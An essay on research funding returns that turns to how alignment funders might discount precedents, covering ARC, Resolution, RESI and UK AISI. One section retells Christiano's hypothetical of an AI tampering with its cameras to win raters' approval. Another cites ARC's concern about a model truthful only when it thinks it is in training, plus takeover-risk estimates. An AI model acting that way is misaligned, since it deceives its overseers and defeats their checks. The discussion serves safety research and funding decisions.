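The gap between single projects and programmes grows as more of the very high estimates stay in the sample. Programmes averaged returns of 42% a year in both the 2000 report and the most heavily trimmed 1998 sample, while single projects averaged 105% in the 2000 report and 67% in the trimmed sample. The highest estimates came disproportionately from evaluations of single projects, as survivorship bias would predict. But it would be a mistake to quote either 18 or 41 points as the size of the bias, because the figure depends so much on how an economist handles a few enormous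 estimates.

Alston and colleagues wrote that the gap "probably" reflects selection bias. Part of it may also arise because evaluations of single projects can easily leave out costs shared with other projects, such as basic science or advising farmers. The USDA Economic Research Service cites one estimate of the return on public agricultural research that falls from 58% to 49% when it includes private spending.

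Estimated returns on whole programmes may still be too high. *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology*, an international assessment of farm research from Weltagrarbericht, notes that highly successful programmes are more likely to be evaluated. Alston and colleagues also found that evaluations done afterwards gave returns 18 points higher than forecasts did, and they suspected that evaluators had chosen successful research to evaluate.

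Institutions that evaluated their own research reported returns 22 points lower than outsiders did. They may know their costs better, or they may report lower figures so that people will believe them. Early in the twentieth century, officials told the US secretary of agriculture, James Wilson, that each dollar of his department's research was bringing the country nearly $1,000 a year. He told them to "cut it down to $500" because nobody would believe the real figure.

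### Very few estimates for basic research

This large literature contains very few estimates for basic research alone, with 11 in the main 1998 analysis and 13 in the 2000 report. In the 2000 report, estimated returns averaged 100% a year for basic research and 64% for the rest, but after adjusting for other features of the studies, the return to basic research was 35 points lower. The margin of error runs from about 85 points lower to 16 points higher, so basic research could return much less than other research or slightly more.

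In *Returns to Food and Agricultural R&D Investments Worldwide, 1958-2015*, Hurley, Pardey and colleagues (2016) found a median return of 30% a year on basic research, the lowest of any type of research, compared with 44% on applied research. They thought this was more likely to reflect the difficulty of measuring the benefits of basic research than a real difference. They may be right, but then the figures can't be used as evidence for the usefulness of basic research either.

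Griliches's 1986 study of American firms was more favourable. Diamond reports that it found basic research raised productivity more than other research did. This puzzled Griliches, because profit-maximising firms should have moved money into basic research until the advantage disappeared. He suggested that basic research might be riskier. Prosperous firms may also be better able to afford it, in which case productivity would lead to basic research as well as result from it. A company's basic research usually has some connection to its business, so the study is evidence about use-inspired work more than about pure theory.

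### What an annual rate hides

Most of these figures are internal rates of return, meaning the interest rate at which a project's benefits, discounted for the time they take to arrive, equal its cost. They are easy to misread as the rate at which money grows. The average in Hurley and colleagues' database of 2,829 evaluations is 59.6% a year. US public agencies spent $4.1 billion on farm research in 2000, and at 59.6% compound interest that spending would be worth about $5,000 trillion by 2030, roughly 40 times the world's annual output.

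It is a mistake to assume that a funder can reinvest the benefits of research at the same rate of return as the research itself. Consumers who save money on bread do not put the savings into equally good research. In *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D*, Rao, Hurley and Pardey assumed instead that benefits would earn 10% a year over 30 years, and the median return fell from 37.5% to 16.4% a year.

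They also calculated benefit-cost ratios, which Griliches had preferred. The ratio is the present value of the benefits divided by the present value of the costs. Its median was 5.4. The two results are consistent, since 1.10 × 5.4<sup>1/30</sup> is 1.164, or growth of 16.4% a year.

A ratio is easier to correct for missing failures. If four uncounted projects of equal cost failed for each one that an economist evaluated, the ratio of 5.4 falls to 5.4 ÷ 5, or about 1.1, which is barely break-even. With only one missing failure per evaluated project, it falls to 2.7. Nobody knows how many failures are missing across the whole literature, but the number must be small for studies that evaluated entire institutions.

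### All academic research at once

An economist can account for failures by measuring the benefits against all the research in a large category, including the research that led to nothing. Mansfield (1991) did this for academic science worldwide in *Academic research and industrial innovation*. He drew a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven industries and asked their research executives which new products and processes would have been delayed by at least a year, or never developed, without academic research from the previous 15 years.

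Executives surveyed by Mansfield estimated that about 11% of new products and 9% of new processes introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed without substantial delay if recent academic research had not been done. For products, the share ranged from 1% in the oil industry to 27% in drugs. The average lag between the academic finding and the product was seven years. The executives thought the products and processes would have arrived at least nine years later on average without the research, and Mansfield assumed a delay of eight years when he estimated the return.

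He then solved this equation for the return, *i*:

*X* × [1/(1 + *i*)<sup>7</sup> + 1/(1 + *i*)<sup>8</sup> + … + 1/(1 + *i*)<sup>14</sup>] = *C*

Here *C* is a year's spending on academic research, excluding the social sciences, in the rich countries and the Soviet Union between 1975 and 1978, and *X* is the yearly benefit. The benefit starts after seven years and lasts for eight, because after that the product would have existed without the research. The estimated return was 28% a year, which implies that each dollar of research brought $1.43 of benefit a year over those eight years.

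This is a much better basis for judging academic research than hybrid corn, because *C* includes every failed experiment and unread paper in the sciences, and the eight-year limit means that Mansfield counted only the counterfactual payoff. If the products would have arrived only three years later without academic research, the same equation still gives about 20%.

The 28% is more sensitive to Mansfield's assumptions about users. He estimated that customers gained eight times as much as the innovating firms earned in gross profit, a ratio he took from earlier studies of particular innovations. He checked it against ten randomly chosen products that had depended on academic research, and the ratio was above eight for each of them. If he left out the gains to customers, the return fell to 10%. It fell to 5% if he also left out products that academic research had helped with but that firms could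 have developed anyway. These assumptions are deliberately harsh, since customers do gain something from new drugs.

Mansfield called his estimate "very tentative". It relies on executives' guesses about what would have happened without academic research, and he did not try to divide the credit between the universities and the firms that developed the products.

### The whole economy

Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) avoided surveys by treating all of a country's research as one investment. Suppose a country spends a share *s* of its income on research and development each year, and this makes income grow at a rate *g*. One year's research then raises income by *g* in every later year. If future income is discounted at a rate *r*, this gain is worth *g*/*r*, so each dollar of research is worth *g*/(*r* × *s*).

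With US growth of 1.8% a year, research spending of 2.7% of income and a discount rate of 5%, the return on research is 0.018 ÷ (0.05 × 0.027), or about $13.30 per dollar. This calculation includes failures, and it also nets out cases where one firm's invention merely takes customers from another. But growth has other causes, such as investment in machines and workers learning on the job. If research causes only half of the growth, the return falls to $6.70. Jones and Summers made adjustments of this kind, including one for the delay before research pays off, and found it hard to get the return below $4 per dollar. Counting better health and gains to other countries could raise it above $20.

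Jones and Summers's calculation is probably the best available evidence that research as a whole does not lose money once failures are counted. But basic research is only about 15% of US research and development, and the calculation would give the same result if all of the benefit came from the other 85%.

### What extra money buys

The estimates for hybrid corn, academic research and the whole economy are average returns. A funder deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the extra money, which economists call the marginal return.

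Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat (2019) measured this return for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Panels of scientists score grant applications, and each panel handles several diseases. The institutes fund applications partly by how they rank within their own panel, so one of two equally good applications can be funded and the other rejected because it faced stronger competition. Some areas of research therefore get more money for reasons unrelated to how promising they are. An extra $10 million produced an average of 2.7 more patents by private companies, and roughly half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

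This method counts failures because the $10 million pays for them too. It also counters the worry that the NIH funds areas where companies were already about to succeed. The value of the patents remains uncertain.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied research spending across the US government. Governments may spend more on research when the economy is doing well, which would make research look more productive than it is. They therefore went through the postwar budget history of five large research agencies and picked out changes that did not respond to the state of the economy. Increases in non-defence research raised business productivity, but only after many years. They first estimated the return at 150% to 300%, and in a later version at 140% to 210%. They found no comparable gain from defence research.

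These returns are far higher than Mansfield's and should be treated with some caution, because research budgets have had few large changes since 1945 and the space race dominates those changes. Still, even a return a quarter as large would be excellent. The money covered everything from moon rockets to medical trials, and pure theory was a tiny part of it.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Azoulay, Li and Sampat, with Matt Clancy, asked what would have happened if the NIH had been 40% smaller. They used reviewers' old scores to identify which grants would have missed out. Just over half of the drugs approved since 2000 had patents that cited research from at least one of those grants, but only a few per cent of the drugs came directly from such a grant. For the others the only link is a citation, so the study gives a reasonable upper limit on how many drugs were at risk, not an estimate of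 how many would have been lost.

| Research | Failures in the cost | Estimated return | Kind of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | Only within hybrid corn research | 40% a year | Average |
| Farm research, median study | Often incomplete | 16.4% a year after correction | Mostly average |
| Academic science, 1975–78 | All | 28% a year, or 5% on the harshest assumptions | Average |
| All US research and development | All | $13.30 per dollar, or at least $4 after adjustments | Average |
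| NIH grants | All | 2.7 patents per extra $10 million | Marginal |
| US non-defence government research | All | 140% to 210% | Marginal |

### Kealey's case against public funding

Few scholars argue that public research is a bad investment. When Alston and colleagues looked for dissenters on farm research in 1998, they named only two works, one by Terence Kealey, a British biochemist. They also admitted that agricultural scientists have a vested interest in believing their work is good for the world.

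*The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (Kealey, 1996) argues from history that public money for science mostly displaces private money, and displaces more than it provides. Britain led the Industrial Revolution with very little state support for science, while France spent generously and fell behind. The United States became the world's richest country around 1890, half a century before its federal government began to spend heavily on science, and its income per person has not grown noticeably faster since that spending began.

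The steady growth rate is a puzzle for anyone who thinks postwar science funding transformed the economy. One reply is that growth would otherwise have slowed. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that the number of effective researchers in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had not risen, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. A steady growth rate is consistent with funding having had little effect and with funding having prevented a slowdown, so it cannot distinguish between them. Fieldhouse and Mertens have a better test because they look at what happened after particular budgets changed.

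Kealey's history also has gaps. The federal government had paid for agricultural research stations in every state since 1887, and American industry drew heavily on the work of state-supported German universities. In medicine, public funding doesn't generally seem to displace private research, since extra NIH money led to more private patents.

Even if Kealey were right, his argument would count against government funding, not against pure theory. He thinks companies, foundations and wealthy enthusiasts would pay for science if the state did not. Flexner's Institute for Advanced Study opened with a gift from the owners of a department store. A private foundation could accept everything Kealey says about governments and still fund number theory.

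### The OECD's result

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries, gave the sceptics better evidence in *The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries* (2003). Its economists compared growth rates across countries from the 1970s to the 1990s and found that countries whose businesses did more research grew faster. Research by universities and government laboratories had no such benefit, and in some regressions it was associated with slower growth. The economists suggested that, taken at face value, this meant public research was using resources that companies could have used better.

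They also gave reasons not to take it at face value. Much public research aims at health, defence or basic knowledge, whose benefits either do not show up in national income or take a long time to do so. Comparisons of a couple of dozen countries are also fragile, because the countries differ in many other ways and a government may increase research spending in response to a struggling economy.

Dominique Guellec and Bruno van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, writing for the same organisation in 2001, had allowed for longer delays and reached the opposite conclusion. In 16 countries between 1980 and 1998, a 1% rise in public research raised productivity by about 0.17% in the long run, slightly more than the 0.13% for business research. The benefit of public research was larger where universities did more of the research and smaller where more of the funding went to defence.

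The two results show how much cross-country estimates depend on the method. The OECD finding is a good reason to distrust confident claims about any particular rate of return, but it is weaker evidence than the NIH study, which compared similar research areas that received different amounts of funding largely by luck.

### Why a high average does not settle the case for pure theory

Suppose research as a whole returns £5 for each pound spent, with every failure counted. Mathematics and statistics receive about 1% of what American universities spend on research, so suppose also that a country spends £100 on research, £1 of it on mathematics. Its total return is £500. If the mathematics returned nothing, the other research returned £5.05 per pound. If the mathematics returned £50 per pound, the other research returned £4.55. Surveys of executives and national growth figures are too imprecise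 to distinguish these cases.

The accounting may also hide some of what mathematics contributes. A drug trial uses statistics, and a brain scanner reconstructs its images with methods that mathematicians developed, but the benefits are counted as returns on medicine and engineering. An economist could in principle trace them to mathematics, but that would again mean working backward from the applications and arguing about which steps were essential.

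The average return is also a poor guide to the return on the next pound. Suppose that total benefits rise with spending raised to the power *b*. The return on an extra pound is then *b* times the average return. If the average is £5 per pound, the next pound returns £2.50 when *b* is 0.5 but only 50p when *b* is 0.1, in which case the funder should not spend it. Reviewers usually fund the proposals they like best first, so there is reason to expect *b* to be below one. Alston and colleagues found no sign of this in farming research, where marginal returns were 7 points higher than average ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The same may not hold for mathematics, where a professor with a secure job will often prove the same theorems with or without a grant.

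Delay also reduces the value of research. Mansfield ignored benefits from research more than 15 years old partly because they count for so little when returns are high. At an interest rate of 20%, a dollar that arrives in 20 years is worth about 3 cents today. Online shopping began using number theory on a large scale in about 1995. At 10% a year, each pound spent on number theory in 1940 would have needed to bring £189 of benefit in 1995 to break even. At 3%, it would have needed £5. Someone who could earn 10% elsewhere, which corrected estimates suggest farm research easily provides, should be much less willing to wait than someone whose money would otherwise sit in government bonds.

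A government that pays for thousands of projects across every science can expect a return near the average. A foundation that pays for ten theoretical programmes will probably miss the few large successes that make the average high. The foundation may still be right to fund them, since society benefits from a success no matter who paid for it, but it cannot use a national rate of return to predict its own results.

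The method that worked for the NIH could also work for theory. Science funders keep reviewers' scores for proposals in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including the rejected ones. A researcher could compare proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, follow both for 20 years, and count how many contributed to a product, a technical standard or widely used software. The sample would have to be large, because few theoretical papers find a use. If 4% of the funded proposals and 3% of the rejected ones led to such a use, the researcher would need about 5,300 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

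## How far an alignment funder should discount the precedents

### Who pays for alignment theory

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is now one of the largest funders of alignment theory. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it calls its $160 million grant to Resolution its largest AI safety grant ever. Resolution is a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate as a training method. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The allowance for computing suggests that the work will not all be theory. Resolution hopes to move towards alignment methods that people can trust more, or else to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

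In its earlier *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety research. It grouped two of them under "Trust from first principles" and cited nuclear power plants and orbital rockets as precedents, saying that people trust these because of validated theories rather than direct trial and error. This understates how much trial and error rocket engineers need. SpaceX lost its first three rockets before one reached orbit in 2008. Rocket engineers could also start from Newton's mechanics, which physicists had been testing for more than two centuries, while alignment theorists have nothing comparable.

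Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), gives a better reason to fund theory, one that doesn't depend on precedent. Open Philanthropy prefers experiments wherever they can answer the question. But some questions concern every possible input to a model, which is too many to test, and researchers may one day be unable to trust what the models tell them. Open Philanthropy was much less keen on work about the nature of agency. It warned that the topic has had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability", and that the funder might not be able to tell useful proposals from useless ones.

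UK AISI says it chose the research areas for its Alignment Project partly because the AI safety community "currently underrates" them. It wants complexity theorists to provide formal guarantees for methods in which weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, and to prove that some such methods cannot work. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, it asks for the theoretical limits on what an AI system can hide about its behaviour.

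UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, a shortlist of 101 and 60 grants. The projects go well beyond theory. One team of economists is studying which incentives and rules would keep AI systems in check, and a Stanford team is testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The institute said at the time that a second round would open in the summer, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

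Applicants for an Alignment Project grant had to show that their research was "actionable", which UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* defines as having clear, tangible outputs and a route into practice. So the project funds use-inspired theory, and its officials do not need Flexner's argument to defend it.

The cryptographic precedent matters more to the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit whose leaders include cryptographers. RESI aims for breakthroughs "comparable to foundational cryptographic primitives", which are basic building blocks such as public-key encryption. Its founders argue that they have already turned vague ideas into precise definitions and working mechanisms. That is evidence of their skill, but only weak evidence that the same approach will work for AI safety.

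Funders also have precedents of their own. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, now a well-known training programme for alignment researchers. It says that many of the funder's most important grantees did not look important at first. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, also told Semafor, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the funder's early bets on AI had "aged really well". They may have, but these examples were chosen after they had succeeded. Coefficient Giving has records of its other 2019 grants and could publish the outcomes of all of them.

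### Rejecting an algorithm on paper

Christiano illustrates ARC's method with an example in *My research methodology*. An AI system watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the system picks the actions whose videos they rate highest.

Christiano then looks for a plausible story in which this goes badly wrong. Suppose the system comes to understand the world better than the people rating the videos. It could find a plan for tampering with the cameras so that they show a scene better than anything it could really bring about, and the raters would approve the plan. Christiano does not know whether or when this would happen, but the story contradicts nothing he knows, so he rejects the algorithm.

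He then considers a repair in which AI assistants tell the raters what they have missed. He finds a story that defeats this too, in which the system knows things about events outside the cameras' view that are too complicated to break into pieces for the assistants to check. A third proposal is to search only for models of the world that people can understand. His first story against this one turned out to be inconsistent, because the system would have had to simulate in detail the computer it was running on, but a revised story held up.

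In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm that nobody can tell a failure story about at 25–50%. He would also count finding an explanation of why every algorithm fails in some simple case as a victory. He expected that even a good algorithm would need experiments and engineering afterwards, which would take orders of magnitude more investment than the theory.

The method appeals to a funder mainly because its failures take little time. A researcher can reject an idea in an afternoon, whereas the cryptographers who developed SIKE lost eleven years. But the method can also reject too much. Applied strictly in 1977, it would have ruled out RSA, because it was plausible that someone would find a fast way to factor. Cryptographers openly stated their assumption that factoring is hard and watched for attacks. Christiano will also add an assumption when every algorithm seems bound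 to fail, so in practice the method depends on which assumptions its users will accept.

### Christiano's return to ARC

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director and described its research agenda as an "ambitious bet". He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. ARC's work is meant as a backup in case they do.

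ARC wants to explain why neural networks behave as they do. Anyone can measure how many randomly generated maths problems a model solves, but nobody can predict that rate from the model's internal calculations. If researchers understood why a model behaves well during training, they could predict when it would stop behaving well, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. They could then use those predictions to train it better.

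The plan requires such explanations to exist, which Christiano thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every regularity that surprised them. It also requires computers to be able to find the explanations about as easily as training finds the behaviour, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

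His appeal to history suffers less from survivorship bias than the usual list of successes, because mathematicians and physicists tend to make their unexplained puzzles famous. The bigger problem is how long an explanation can take. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and explained it in 1957, and a backup plan for AI can't wait 46 years.

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, a fiftieth of the risk. If all of that reduction came from the 10% chance of full success, full success would have to remove a fifth of the risk on average. He says some of it comes through smaller routes, so full success would need to remove less than that. These are his guesses about his own organisation, made while he was recruiting for it. But they already contain a large discount, and he expects that if ARC is going to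 fail, there is a good chance its researchers will know within 6 to 12 months.

In a 2011 post on the value of theory, Christiano argued that mathematicians could wait to develop new mathematics until people needed it. Most of that criticism doesn't apply to ARC's work, because the work starts from a stated problem, but some of it does. Christiano estimates a 70–80% chance that current methods will hold up until AI is broadly superhuman, so nobody yet knows whether the world will need ARC's theory. Under a strict policy of waiting, he would not develop it yet.

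Christiano answers that waiting would do too much harm. If existing methods failed, he expects people would have months or years to find new ones, while emergencies took up most of their attention. This is consistent with his earlier view if the 2011 rule is a judgment about the harm from delay, since waiting for a theory is reasonable when delay is harmless. A defender of pure theory could also say that mathematics has to exist before the emergency, but Christiano can describe the emergency and say which theory would help.

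### The discount in steps

A funder can turn all this into a rough calculation:

1. Choose a reference class of past programmes.
2. Take the base rate for that class from forward studies.
3. Multiply by the counterfactual share, the part of a success's value that would not have come anyway.
4. Multiply by the chance that the result arrives in time for anyone to use it.
5. Compare the answer with the cost.

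Suppose, for illustration, that the base rate is 5%, the counterfactual share is 50% and the chance of arriving in time is 40%. Multiplying them gives 1%, so the average success would have to be worth more than 100 times the cost of a programme to justify funding one.

The 5% matches two of the medical figures, the share of promising technologies that were licensed and the share of NIH grants that led to a paper cited in a patent on a marketed drug. The 50% is a guess. The 40% is based on the assumptions that AI developers will need the result within ten years and that 5% of the remaining eventual successes arrive each year, which gives 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40. With a three-year deadline, the figure would be 14%.

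| Change to the example | Combined chance | Average success must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100 times the cost |
| Base rate of 1% | 0.2% | 500 times |
| Base rate of 20% | 4% | 25 times |
| Counterfactual share of 10% | 0.2% | 500 times |
| Counterfactual share of 90% | 1.8% | 56 times |
| 14% arrive in time | 0.35% | 286 times |
| 80% arrive in time | 2% | 50 times |
| All three low (1%, 10%, 14%) | 0.014% | about 7,100 times |
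| All three high (20%, 90%, 80%) | 14.4% | 7 times |

Reasonable people could defend figures at either end, and the results differ by a factor of about 1,000. The calculation is still useful because it shows where two funders disagree, for example if one thinks theorists rarely succeed and the other thinks they succeed too late.

A funder can also easily discount for late successes twice. The medical studies behind the 5% stopped after about 20 years, so that figure already excludes successes that came later. On the assumption above, 64% of eventual successes arrive within 20 years and 40% within ten, so about 62% of the successes such a study counts would have come within ten years. Using 62% instead of 40% raises the combined chance from 1% to about 1.6%.

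RSA would score poorly on these steps. Its lead of perhaps three years over the alternatives is about a tenth of its three decades of wide use, so its counterfactual share is nearer 10% than 50%. Neither RSA nor zero-knowledge proofs would have met a ten-year deadline for wide use.

The counterfactual share for an alignment result could be much higher than for RSA. Online shopping would have been worth nearly as much if it had started three years late. But if AI developers need a safety method during a short, dangerous period, one that arrives three years late may be worth nothing, and in that case whoever provides it on time deserves most of the credit. The tight deadline also makes success less likely.

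A funder should also ask whether the research would have happened without its money. For a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, UK AISI's *Grants* asks for research that "would not otherwise occur". If there is an even chance that someone else would have paid for the same work, the 100 in the example becomes 200.

For a funder who thinks AI could kill everyone, almost any grant with a real chance of reducing that risk is worth its cost, whether it supports theory, experiments or policy. Reducing the risk by 0.4 percentage points, the size of Christiano's estimate, would save about 33 million lives on average. So the funder has to compare theory with other work it could fund to reduce the same risk. If experiments with a combined 3% chance of success cost the same as theory with a combined 1% chance, and success would be worth about as much in either case, the funder should pay for the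 experiments first.

### Which past cases alignment theory resembles

The base rate depends on the reference class, and there are good arguments for at least two.

Supporters of alignment theory can say that it is use-inspired research in Stokes's sense, and some evidence suggests that such research has a better record than undirected research. Project Hindsight found that research with a military purpose was about four times as likely, per dollar, to end up in a weapon. After Diffie and Hellman specified what public-key encryption should do, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took about five months to submit a solution. That record would justify a fairly small discount.

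But use-inspired theory has failures too. Knapsack encryption, SIKE and multilinear maps all had a clear practical purpose, and attackers still broke them.

Sceptics can put alignment theory in a less promising class, theory about things that nobody yet understands well. Cryptographers prove theorems about algorithms they have chosen and written down completely, whereas nobody can say exactly what a trained neural network has learned to do. Kelvin's theory of atoms and Zeeman's model of prison riots failed for a similar reason. Their mathematics was sound but did not describe real atoms or prisons.

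Christiano replies that theorists can learn a lot from simplified cases, and he doubts that a method that fails for a simple form of reasoning would work for a complicated one. This is a good reason to trust theorists who say a method fails, since one convincing counterexample is enough. It is a much weaker reason to trust them when they say a method works, because that claim covers every case, including the complicated ones they left out. So impossibility results and failure stories may deserve a smaller discount than guarantees. They can also be useful sooner, because developers can drop a bad method faster than they can build a good one.

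Some experts would set the base rate far lower than 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Irving in August 2026 (transcribed by the forum user gustaf, 2026, in *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, reference classes drawn from ordinary science won't help much, because aligning superhuman AI is harder than the problems in them.

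Alignment programmes also belong in different reference classes, so a funder should estimate a separate base rate for each class. RESI wants to design systems whose safety its researchers can analyse before anyone uses them, which is close to what cryptographers do. ARC is trying to explain networks that already exist, which is closer to physics. Debate falls between the two, because the researchers choose the rules but not how the players think.

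Suppose a funder thinks alignment theory is equally likely to belong to a class with a 10% base rate of success or one with a 1% base rate. The average is 5.5%. If 20 programmes each had an independent 5.5% chance, at least one would succeed 68% of the time. But all 20 belong to the same class, so the chance of at least one success is the average of 88% (if the base rate is 10%) and 18% (if it is 1%), or about 53%. Spreading money across many theorists therefore gives less protection than it seems to, and some of the money should go to work that doesn't depend on the same assumptions.

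### Evidence that could replace the precedents

A funder can learn more from what a programme has produced in its first two years than from anything that happened in 1977.

One good sign for a theoretical program is that other researchers use its intermediate results. ARC has some evidence of this. UK AISI's list of problems it hoped others would solve included ARC's conjecture that an outrageous coincidence in a computation always has a reason. Open Philanthropy invited work on estimating how often a model will do something very rare, another problem that an ARC researcher helped define. But the people involved form a small circle. Irving, for example, worked at UK AISI before Resolution, and much of the institute's list concerns debate. Use by an AI company with no connection to the theorists would be stronger evidence.

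Tests on real models are better still. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, for example, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. A theory that could estimate the rate from the model's internal workings would avoid that testing, and could also estimate rates far too low to measure. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to start with behaviour common enough to measure by testing, so that they could check the theory's estimates. A theory that passes these checks may still be wrong about much rarer behaviour, but one that fails them can be dropped at once. For another research area, Open Philanthropy's guide required theorists to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims, and asked for tests on real language models as early as possible.

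Staged grants let a funder act on this evidence. Suppose 100 programmes cost £1 million each and five will succeed. Funding them all costs £100 million, or £20 million per success. Suppose instead that the funder first gives each programme £200,000, and that within two years outsiders are using the results of 60% of the programmes that will eventually succeed and 10% of those that won't. That is three future successes and 9.5 future failures on average. The funder gives these 12.5 programmes the other £800,000 each and stops the rest. It spends £30 million in total for three successes, or £10 million each, and a programme that reaches the second stage has a 24% chance of success.

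This saves money, but two of the five successes never got their second payment. Those two might be like quaternions, slow to attract any users. A funder that needs results within ten years can accept that loss more easily than one that is paying for mathematics in general.

Existing grants are only partly staged in this sense. The last $52 million of Resolution's grant depends on hiring and computing needs, which show whether the organisation is growing, not whether its ideas are right. The Alignment Project normally pays its researchers monthly in arrears after they report on milestones, which catches stalled projects but may not catch those that prove neat theorems nobody needs. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three to six months to people with unusual ideas for aligning superhuman AI. Christiano hopes to learn within 6 to 12 months whether ARC's bet is failing, so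 that period would make a natural first stage.

UK AISI could also study the outcomes of its own grants. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so the other 41 could serve as a comparison group. If it followed all 101 for five years and recorded whose results outsiders had used, it would learn how often such research is used and roughly whether the funding helped. With numbers this small, it could detect only a large difference between the groups, but nobody currently has any figure for alignment theory.

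### When AI systems can prove the theorems

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, sometimes in a matter of days, and computers could check many of the proofs line by line. Proofs now cost a funder of theory much less than they did when cryptographers worked on RSA or zero-knowledge proofs.

The benefit of cheaper proofs depends on their share of a programme's cost. Suppose a £1 million programme spends £200,000 on finding the right question, £500,000 on proving theorems, and £300,000 on testing the result and persuading developers to use it. If the cost of proofs falls by 99%, the programme costs £505,000. At a combined chance of success of 1%, the average success then has to be worth £50.5 million to cover the cost, down from £100 million. Even free proofs would lower that figure only to £50 million.

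Cheap proofs also reduce the counterfactual share. If any laboratory can prove a theorem within days of needing it, proving it five years earlier is worth little. If the share falls from 50% to 25%, the combined chance is 0.5% and the average success has to be worth £101 million, so the funder is no better off than before. Christiano's 2011 advice to wait until people need a theory becomes more sensible for proofs than it was when he gave it.

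That advice is less convincing for the work of stating questions. The theorem behind knapsack encryption was true but did not cover the easy cases that the system used, so checking its proof by computer would not have revealed the problem. Christiano expects that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" for some time, meaning plausible work made to look good in the short term. He also thinks this will make it harder to take on ambitious projects that people have not already organised into clear tasks. If he is right, money spent now on stating problems precisely will be worth more, because AI systems can start on the proofs as soon as the problems are stated.

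UK AISI's list of open problems contains both kinds of work. One type of debate has a "prover" that breaks a hard question into smaller claims and an "estimator" that judges how likely each claim is to be true. Existing theorems show that, under certain conditions, the prover's claims will mostly be correct. UK AISI asks whether the estimator can work with less computing power. This is a well-defined mathematical problem and a good one to give to an AI system.

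The institute also asks how to tell whether several pieces of evidence are independent. If five independent checks each miss a flaw one time in ten, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. If all five rely on the same source, they may all miss it one time in ten. An AI system cannot prove a theorem that settles whether the evidence in real arguments is independent, because that depends on the arguments and the people judging them.

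Applying results may not become easier either. Companies left mathematically sound privacy tools unused because they had little reason to adopt them, and an AI company might likewise decline to adopt a safety method that slows its product. It may also have to find one useful theorem among thousands that AI systems have produced.

If AI systems could produce proofs easily, a funder could measure a base rate much more quickly. It could take a published list of open problems in alignment theory, such as UK AISI's, have AI systems attempt every problem, and count how many of the solutions an AI developer was using three years later. The list would exist before anyone knew the outcome, so the count would include the failures.
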